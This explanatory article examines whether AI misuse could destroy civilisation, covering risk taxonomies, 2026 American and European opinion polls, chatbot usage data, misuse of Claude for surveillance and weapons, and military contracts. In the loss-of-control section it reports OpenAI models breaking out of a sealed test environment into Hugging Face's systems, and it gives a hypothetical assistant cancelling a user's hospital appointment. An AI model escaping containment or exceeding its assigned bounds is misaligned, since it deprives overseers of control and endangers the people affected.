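# Could misuse of AI destroy civilisation, and does it matter that AI applications are not meant to harm people?

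## What does it mean to say that misuse of AI could destroy civilisation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work normally requiring human intelligence, such as writing, recognising images or planning a task. Misuse of AI means deliberately using it to harm others. The best-documented cases, such as fraud with cloned voices, fake sexual images and malicious code, are on the scale of ordinary crime. Some researchers and many members of the public fear that people could use AI to do far greater harm, by bringing down the institutions and supply systems that large societies depend on. A common reply is that companies build AI applications to help people, not to harm them.

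It can be true both that misuse of AI could destroy civilisation and that AI applications are not meant to harm people. The first claim is true if some person could do enough damage with some AI system, while the second concerns only what the makers intend. A company may sincerely build a chatbot to help biologists with their experiments, and a stranger may then ask it for help with a weapon. The company's good intentions do not determine whether the stranger succeeds. "Could" also covers both a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance, and experts' estimates differ widely.

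Much of the difficulty comes from how versatile current systems are. A spam filter does one job and offers an attacker little. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of task and was not built for one particular use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, points out that systems able to write working software also help people create malware, and that systems able to summarise scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. This property is called dual use, which means that people can use a tool or finding meant for good ends to do harm.

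Dual use alone does not show that AI makes the world more dangerous, because an attacker might do equally well without it. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better someone does a task with AI than with other tools such as internet search. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with an AI model, and a comparison group attempts the same task with the internet alone. For weapons, researchers often have to use a similar but harmless task, such as growing a low-risk bacterium, because a realistic study could break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They must then judge how well the result applies to the real task.

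### Misuse, accident, loss of control and competition

Misuse is only one way AI can do damage. In an everyday case, a fraudster clones a woman's voice, rings her father and asks him for money. The software works as it should, and the harm comes from the person using it.

In an accident, a system fails to work as intended and hurts someone nobody meant to hurt. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that misinterprets its surroundings and crashes.

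Loss of control means harm from an AI system acting in ways that neither its maker nor its user wanted. That definition would also cover the car crash, but Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates models that fail at something people want from models that succeed at something people do not want. Loss of control is the second kind, which distinguishes it from the crash. For example, a digital assistant that has to find an hour for a meeting might cancel its user's hospital appointment. In a more serious case in July 2026, recounted by The Tribune in *TechTonic*, OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a person carrying out the attack. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for still worse cases, in which systems operate outside anyone's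 control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

Competition can also cause harm, even when nobody intends it and no machine malfunctions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this structural risk, and give the example of an Uber self-driving vehicle that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make their vehicle look bad beside competitors' cars, at a time when their unit was under threat of closure. Competition between states can be dangerous in the same way. If AI allowed one nuclear power to track another's missile submarines, the second might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if both governments wanted only to defend themselves.

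Some real cases fall between accident and misuse. Someone who releases a system knowing that it might cause a disaster does not intend the disaster, but "accident" sounds too innocent. One reader of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took it to mean that perhaps most of the risk to humanity's future lies in this sort of negligence. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that people already attach blame to the word "accident" when a product is involved, as when they call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

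### Whose intent?

Saying that AI is "not meant" to harm people doesn't specify whose intention counts. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention a chemical-design tool whose makers built it to reduce the toxicity of molecules. In an early demonstration, trivial modifications were enough to make it increase toxicity instead.

The maker's aim is what the developer hopes to achieve, here perhaps safer medicines and perhaps also revenue. The intended purpose is the use for which the maker designs and offers the product, here the search for less toxic molecules. These two usually agree, though a firm could offer a face-recognition product for finding lost children while counting mainly on surveillance contracts. The user's aim is what the person using the product wants. A researcher who wants to give a warning and a poisoner could make the same modification. The system's goal is what the software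 works towards, which after the modification was greater toxicity. The word "goal" here doesn't imply malice or awareness.

The reassurance that AI applications are not meant to harm people is about what their makers intend, but misuse starts with what a user intends, which the makers do not choose.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Under this definition, misuse can happen only when the developer did not want the harm, so the developer's good intentions are hardly evidence that misuse will not happen. But the definition also excludes an army that fires an AI-guided weapon as its manufacturer intended. Bengio and colleagues define malicious use more broadly, as using something to cause harm intentionally,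 regardless of what the maker wanted. The broader definition suits a question about civilisation better, since a government with purpose-built weapons may be able to do far more damage than a criminal with a chatbot.

Making AI obedient does not solve the problem either. Alignment researchers try to ensure that a system pursues what its designers or users want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that their success would leave a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse and might well increase it. The paper considers a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work. If such a system did not do what its operators wanted, a would-be dictator among them could not rely on it to carry out a plan. If it obeyed reliably, whoever commanded it would hold more power than any present technology confers, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt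 that any human deserves that much trust.

They do not think the choice is unavoidable. They argue that some alignment methods could in principle avoid raising the risk of misuse, although many current ones plausibly raise it. The argument depends heavily on assuming an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity. For today's systems, they suggest only that a milder version of the trade-off might exist.

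### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, but writers set different thresholds for it. Chin defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Several million people are roughly one in a thousand of those now alive, or fewer, and the COVID-19 pandemic killed that many without destroying any civilisation. Shah and colleagues use "severe harm" to mean incidents consequential enough to do significant harm to humanity. They give no number, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the same epidemic qualifies.

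Civilisational collapse is the lasting breakdown of the institutions and supply systems that large societies depend on, though some people survive. The number of deaths does not determine whether a society has collapsed. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, but working states remained afterwards. A long failure of electricity and food distribution might kill few people on its first day and still end a society if nobody managed to repair it. Chin's phrase about disrupting the global order is closer to a description of collapse than the figure for deaths is, but even a severe disruption can be temporary.

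Extinction is the death of every human. If 99% of people died, more than 80 million would remain, about the population of Germany.

Chin uses "existential risk" for a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and treats it as a subset of catastrophic risk. Extinction would qualify, and so might a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, although people often take the term to mean only extinction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count such a seizure of power among the misuse catastrophes they fear. Power stations and supermarkets might keep working under such a tyranny, so it need not involve collapse in the sense given above.

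Evidence for one of these outcomes therefore gives limited support to the next. Proof that AI had helped someone kill a thousand people would not settle whether anyone could kill a million, let alone everyone. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, which summarises an analysis by MIT Technology Review, reaches a similar view. It describes credible routes from AI to deaths, cyberattacks and biological threats, but says the step from there to extinction remains highly uncertain. One contributor to that analysis saw no realistic way to kill everyone with present-day capabilities, while another was more cautious.

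### How the concern developed

Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) after a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford with specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. They set out to analyse AI and malicious intent together, which they said nobody had yet done comprehensively. They defined malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They left out accidents, mass unemployment and races between actors who mean no harm, and considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

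Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. They also expected it to enable attacks that humans could not manage unaided, such as directing a swarm of thousands of tiny drones, and to make attacks more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. They sorted the dangers into digital, physical and political security. Biology, now central to the discussion, did not have its own category, and the report was not about the end of civilisation.

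The tone had changed by 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories did not specify how extinction might come about, so people could sign whether they worried about terrorists or about machines that humans could not control. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation among other urgent risks that societies could manage at the same time. Critics, including some at Human Rights Watch, replied that scientists should focus on the known harms of AI instead of speculative ones.

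Governments wanted a shared account of the evidence, so after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain they set up the International AI Safety Report. Its first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second, by Bengio and colleagues, in February 2026. The second edition divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the wide adoption of AI across society, and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

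The evidence on malicious use in the 2026 edition becomes more indirect as the possible harm grows. Fraud and fake intimate images are well documented, though nobody has good figures for how common they are. Criminals and state-linked groups actively use AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. For biological weapons, they relied largely on tests of knowledge and skill. One model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, and several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons. It remained unclear how much the need for materials and equipment still holds attackers back.

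Bengio and colleagues discussed extinction under the topic of loss of control, and noted that some experts find it plausible and others do not. They judged that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities. Their evidence ended before December 2025, more than six months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger then gave a personal estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade, which the Los Angeles Times examined in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2018 report, called for a more measured pace of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the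 idea, The Tribune reported, and President Trump dismissed the warnings.

Coxon and Hubinger were talking mainly about losing control of AI. Several people who responded to them saw the danger as coming from humans instead. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, wrote that he worried less about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. The Los Angeles Times, in *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), reported that many AI researchers think the danger of nuclear war also comes from people, nations or groups using AI against their adversaries. It also quoted Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on extreme risks, who dismissed the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi" that helps AI companies recruit.

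Concern about biological misuse had been growing separately. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a statement, agreed in London that April, in which an international group of experts warned that as AI gets better at tasks such as pathogen design, a would-be attacker needs less expertise. In September Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments as well as a more dangerous virus.

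## How many people fear it, and what exactly do they fear?

Between a quarter and three-quarters of Americans fear that AI could end humanity, depending on how a pollster words the question. When asked to compare the two risks, more worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting by itself. But no pollster appears to have asked directly whether misuse of AI could destroy civilisation, so nobody knows how common that fear is.

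### The main American polls

The highest figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults released on 30 September. In it, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Public First, a London firm, polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 15% thought the risk very low, 7% saw none and 15% could not say, according to *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* by the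 Russian news agency Interfax.

The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans to rate several possible consequences of the growth of AI. Of those asked, 33% called human extinction a "high risk", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

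| Answer counted | Share | Poll | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of humanity "almost certain" | 17% | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | The Express Tribune |
| Extinction likely | 27% | The Argument, May–June 2026 | Jain |
| "High risk" of extinction | 33% | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | The Pulse of NH |
| "Almost certain" or significant risk | 37% | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | The Express Tribune |
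| Very concerned about human survival | 38% | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University |
| At least a moderate risk | 63% | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | The Express Tribune |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 73% | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University |

### Why the figures range from 27% to 73%

The four polls disagree less than their headlines suggest. Apart from the 17% who chose "almost certain", the stronger answers in all four come to between 27% and 38%. The figures above 60% include the milder answers too.

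People can be concerned about extinction without expecting it, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may well be concerned, because the loss would be total, and would still answer "no" if asked whether extinction is likely. Quinnipiac's wording also makes it easy to report concern, since respondents need only worry that future systems "could potentially" threaten survival.

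A "moderate risk" is harder to interpret, because one person may mean one chance in a hundred and another one chance in three. It is also a comfortable answer for people who have never thought about the matter. Public First recorded no answer for 15% of its respondents, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's are missing from its totals. Quinnipiac's polling method may explain some of that difference. For Quinnipiac University's March release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults and read out four levels of concern without offering "don't know", so people who were unsure may have picked one of the four.

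Some people may also use a question about survival to express a general dislike of AI. In the March poll, 38% were very concerned about AI in general, in response to a question that did not mention extinction. In September, the same share were very concerned about human survival. The two polls had different respondents, so the match could be a coincidence, but one would normally expect fewer people to be very concerned about the worst outcome than about the technology as a whole.

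Timing may also explain some of the spread. The Argument finished its poll before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and before the resignation and warnings of September. It also questioned registered voters, whereas the September polls covered all adults. Nobody can separate the effect of events from the effect of wording without polls that asked the same kind of sample the same question before and after.

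### How psychologists measure the fear

Psychologists usually combine the answers to several questions, because a single answer depends a good deal on mood and wording. In 2021, Cornelia Sindermann, Christian Montag and colleagues published a short questionnaire called the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) in German, Chinese and English. People rate their agreement with each of five statements from 0 to 10. Two statements, on trusting AI and on AI benefiting humankind, measure acceptance. The other three measure fear: that the person fears AI, that AI will destroy humankind, and that AI will cause many job losses.

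The fear score has only modest reliability. Researchers commonly check reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how consistently a set of items measures one thing. In its standardised form, for *k* items whose average correlation with one another is *r*, it is

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Three items with an average correlation of 0.4 give an alpha of 0.67, while ten items with the same correlation would give 0.87. Many researchers want at least 0.7, and the ATAI fear score has tended to be around or a little below that. Some of the shortfall is due to keeping the questionnaire short enough to finish in under a minute. The rest probably arises because the items ask about different fears. Someone may be certain that AI will take jobs but find it absurd that AI could destroy humankind.

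This matters more for judging one person, whose score could shift noticeably on another day, than for comparing the averages of large groups. It also means that a high fear score does not show that someone fears extinction, because much of the score can come from worry about jobs. A researcher interested in extinction has to look at the one item about it, and then loses the advantage of combining several items.

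Even the item "AI will destroy humankind" has limits. It is a flat prediction, so someone who sees a one-in-ten chance should mostly disagree with it, however frightened they are. A rating of 4 out of 10 doesn't mean a 40% probability. The item also describes AI as the destroyer, so someone who fears terrorists armed with AI may not know how to answer.

### Fear of people, or fear of machines?

Quinnipiac came closest to separating the two fears. It asked Americans which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity. Another 33% chose harm to humanity from autonomous AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. More people chose human misuse even though the news that month was full of stories about rogue agents, which might have been expected to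 push answers the other way.

In Quinnipiac's results, 73% are concerned about humanity's survival and 52% are more concerned about human use, so between 25% (73 + 52 − 100) and 52% of adults must be in both groups. The headline figures do not show where in that range the true overlap lies, so they do not support the conclusion that most Americans think misuse could wipe out humanity.

Even people in the overlap may not fear extinction through misuse. Someone might think only a runaway AI could kill everyone, consider that improbable, and worry more about criminals and hostile governments because they seem certain to cause at least some harm. The phrase "harm to humanity" doesn't specify how much harm. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, summarised the finding as worry about people using AI to harm "others", which could include ordinary fraud.

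The comparison can also understate fear of misuse, because each person could give only one answer. Someone who picked autonomous agents may be almost as afraid of a terrorist with a chatbot. Quinnipiac's results support the more limited conclusion that concern about survival is widespread and that more Americans put human use first when they have to choose.

Another poll had a similar result without making people choose between the two fears. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults, carried out with the polling firm YouGov on 16–18 September. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others, so many had both fears. CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* reports that a large portion of Americans believe other countries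 could use AI models to harm humans.

The question closest to catastrophic misuse appears in Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults conducted for the American advocacy group on 6–11 September 2025. Asked whether, in the next few years, "AI could be used in ways that are dangerous", such as developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons, or blackmailing users, 63% of respondents said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

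That question used both blackmail and nuclear weapons as examples, which differ enormously in scale, so a respondent who thought only the blackmail was possible would still have to answer yes. The examples also raised alarming possibilities just before people answered. And a use can be dangerous without threatening civilisation. The 63% are best understood as people who think serious misuse is possible, and most experts on the subject would agree with them.

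Pollsters have paid even less attention to civilisational collapse. They ask about "human survival", "extinction", "the end of humanity" or whether AI will "destroy humanity". Only the last phrase could easily suggest a ruined society with survivors, and pollsters can't tell which respondents read it that way.

Many more people see a high risk of less extreme harms than of extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54% that economic inequality would rise, compared with 33% for extinction. The American public seems to worry about both extinction and nearer harms, and more about the nearer ones, although some critics say that talk of doom distracts from present harm. The hacking question did not specify whether a criminal or the AI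 itself would be responsible.

### Who has become more afraid

Americans were already uneasy about AI before the events of 2026. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,440 adults, 61% agreed that AI could threaten humanity's future and 22% disagreed, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity's future at risk*. The 61% isn't directly comparable with Quinnipiac's 73%, because the pollsters asked different questions in different ways.

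YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* allows a fairer comparison over time. The share of liberals who worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

Since the older Reuters poll, Democratic voters have replaced Republican voters as the more worried group. In 2023, 70% of Donald Trump's voters were worried, against 60% of Joe Biden's supporters. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, against 60% of Trump's. But the same share of each camp, 17%, thought destruction almost certain, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

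General attitudes to AI have moved in a similar direction. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults in a June survey were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Almost all of that rise had happened by 2023. Since then, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It has not changed significantly among people nearer the centre of either party.

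Some of these answers must reflect politics, or the news each group follows, because AI has not become more dangerous to liberals than to conservatives. Still, general concern about AI differs somewhat from fear of extinction. Conservative Republicans became much less concerned about AI in daily life, while the share of conservatives worried about the end of humanity did not change.

The partisan divide is also wider for stronger levels of concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an Economist poll of 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 24 points, whereas the gap between Harris and Trump voters was 10 points when the threshold was a moderate risk.

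### Outside the United States

Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for Politico on 13–15 September. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports that between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, while between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* (in Romanian) adds that the share seeing at least a moderate risk was close to two-thirds in the United States, France, Britain and Canada, so people in Germany and Spain were less worried.

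In the United States, 17% thought destruction almost certain, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries. If that is a simple average, the other five countries averaged about 11%.

Yet Europeans are less hostile to AI than these figures might suggest. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. When asked about AI's merits, 41% to 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral answers or said they didn't know. Public First also surveyed France, and many of the French people who told it there was a moderate risk probably had no settled opinion about AI.

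Opinion worldwide is more favourable still. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more adults with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. This is consistent with the six-country poll, because someone can like a technology, use it every day and still think it carries some risk of disaster. But it suggests that alarm in a handful of rich Western countries may be a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

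### Why so few people vote on it

Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction treat it as a top political issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% of all voters thought so but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. That leaves about 2% who both expected extinction and named AI. They are only about a third of the 6% who named AI, so most of that 6% seem to have other reasons for naming it, perhaps their jobs.

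Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives, and compares it with abortion. Polls gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the country, would hurt Republicans in 2022. Opinion moved once the ruling had been overturned. The Argument's own results fit this explanation. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI has already arrived. The ABC poll also fits, since 57% called AI bad for society but only 49% called it bad for them personally.

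Voters may also see little point in choosing a candidate based on AI policy. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Some respondents may also not fully believe their own answer, since telling a pollster that humanity is doomed has no consequences for them.

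The claim in Jain's title that these voters "don't care" goes too far, though. Respondents could name only two issues, so someone struggling with rent may have put prices and healthcare first while still wanting the government to act on AI. Many people clearly do want that. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and in the Associated Press-NORC poll about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Argument also asked its question before September, and AI may rank higher among voters' concerns now.

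### Do people believe that AI companies mean well?

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Similarly, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reports that people trust the makers of AI even less than they trust AI itself.

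People can distrust someone without believing that person wants to hurt them. A patient may distrust a surgeon for being greedy, careless or badly trained, without suspecting the surgeon of wanting to harm anyone. Quinnipiac's question does not separate these reasons for distrust from suspicion of malice, so a respondent could have had any of them in mind.

CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a CBS poll of 2,064 adults, conducted on 13–15 May 2026, that covered why AI companies encourage the use of AI. Large majorities thought the companies do so to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they also do so to advance science and medicine and to make people's tasks simpler. CBS did not ask whether the companies intend to harm anyone.

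People also seem to separate a company's honesty about the danger from its efforts to prevent it. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% took the warnings for marketing. But The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

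In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* found that 69.5% of Americans agreed that the use of AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes. More people in the same survey thought such use would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%). Telling people who expect unintended harm that AI is not meant to hurt anyone would do little to calm them, because they can believe that and still expect the harm.

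## Is it true that AI applications are not meant to harm people?

Most AI applications are not meant to harm anyone, but some are. People use chatbots mainly for everyday tasks such as drafting emails and explaining things, and AI companies forbid many harmful uses. Yet armies use AI to help select targets, and some governments use it to track their own citizens. General-purpose models are harder to classify, because their users decide what to do with them.

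### What people use chatbots for

The most detailed evidence comes from the companies that run the chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. To protect privacy, no human read them. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted one message from each conversation into one of 24 categories. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, tested this method by comparing the model's choices with people's on a public set of conversations.

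Practical guidance (such as tutoring or a workout plan), writing, and looking up information made up about 77% of the conversations. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they had supplied. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports more than 1 billion users and finds that the same three uses are still the most common.

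Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classifies conversations with Claude by what they produce, so its figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

| Chatbot and period | Type of use or output | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, mid-2025 | Practical guidance | 29% | Chatterji and colleagues |
| ChatGPT, mid-2025 | Writing | 24% | Chatterji and colleagues |
| ChatGPT, mid-2025 | Seeking information | 24% | Chatterji and colleagues |
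| ChatGPT, 2026 | Images and other media | 7.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude, spring 2026 | Explanations | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude, spring 2026 | Documents and reports | 15% | Anthropic |
| Claude, spring 2026 | Guidance | 11% | Anthropic |

People also use Claude for coding, which was its most common use in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Many other requests also come from people's jobs. Anthropic found that personal use made up only about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. The timing of some requests still reflects daily life. People ask Claude for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average, and tax requests rose sharply just before the American filing deadline in April.

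These categories describe what a request is about, which may not reveal why someone made it. A request to improve an email counts as writing whether the email is an apology or a scam. Chatterji and colleagues left out accounts that OpenAI had banned, so the figures omit some of the people most likely to have meant harm. Companies also choose what to report. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent usage reports by two companies do not mention erotic content, although other evidence shows that people use chatbots for it. The companies may have counted it under a broader heading.

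Outside researchers have started to get a closer look at how people use Claude. In a pilot, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 for researchers at Stanford and the same number for researchers at Oxford, though it ran and paid for the analysis itself.

These gaps are unlikely to overturn the main finding, since harmful requests would have to be hundreds of times more common than anyone suspects to match requests for help with homework and emails. But people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even if only one in a million had a harmful aim, that would be about 2,600 a day.

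Some applications have also done measurable good. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published by Gommers and colleagues in The Lancet in January 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it. The AI group did not have more false alarms. It also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could have been due to chance.

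### What companies and ethics guidelines promise

AI companies publish usage policies that set out what customers may not do. Anthropic's policy prohibits fraud and inciting violence, among other things, and its *Voluntary commitments* describes testing models for such misuse before release. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that the company looks for violations using automated detection and user reports, and takes action against the accounts responsible. These policies are good evidence that the company does not want its products to hurt people, but they also show that it expects some customers to try to use them for harm.

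The principle of doing no harm, which ethicists call non-maleficence, is common in published guidelines but not universal. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of AI principles from companies, governments and other bodies. They found non-maleficence in 60 of them, transparency in 73 and a commitment to doing good in 41. The count for non-maleficence is generous because it includes documents that mention safety, security or precaution. Jobin and colleagues also found that organisations using the same words often disagreed about what they meant and how to apply them.

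Organisations can also change the principles they publish. Google and OpenAI each wrote one of the 84 documents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment by a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI. Between 2024 and 2026, all four gradually dropped those bans and began seeking defence work.

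### Systems for surveillance and attack

Lakana 360 is a surveillance platform in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile operators. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes how someone used Claude to build it. Anthropic believes the person was a consultant in Bamako, the capital, working with the state intelligence service. The platform bypassed a law that required a court order before operators could disclose certain records. Banning the account did not stop the platform, because the finished system ran on other AI models on local computers.

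In China, operators used Claude to score social media posts for political sensitivity and to flag people for what they called "control". Freelancers in Russia worked on a swarm of autonomous drones that destroy themselves when they hit a target. Commercial spyware firms used Claude to build surveillance tools. Iranian operators deployed a malicious browser extension that collected people's identities from social networks.

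These accounts come from Anthropic's own investigators, who had to judge who the users were and what they wanted. If they judged correctly, Claude was not meant to harm people in these cases, but the systems that people built with it were. Anthropic did not want anyone to build Lakana 360, a platform whose whole purpose was to spy on people.

### How AI companies supply armed forces

Military AI includes much besides weapons. Hadlington, Binder and colleagues (2023), in *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context*, describe three broad types: AI that supports office functions such as logistics, AI for attack and defence in cyberspace, and AI for combat, which includes both lethal autonomous weapons and systems that help detect targets.

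American AI companies have agreed to do military work that goes well beyond logistics. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept, a news site, obtained by suing the government. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage" or otherwise help the armed forces, with uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom decline a request.

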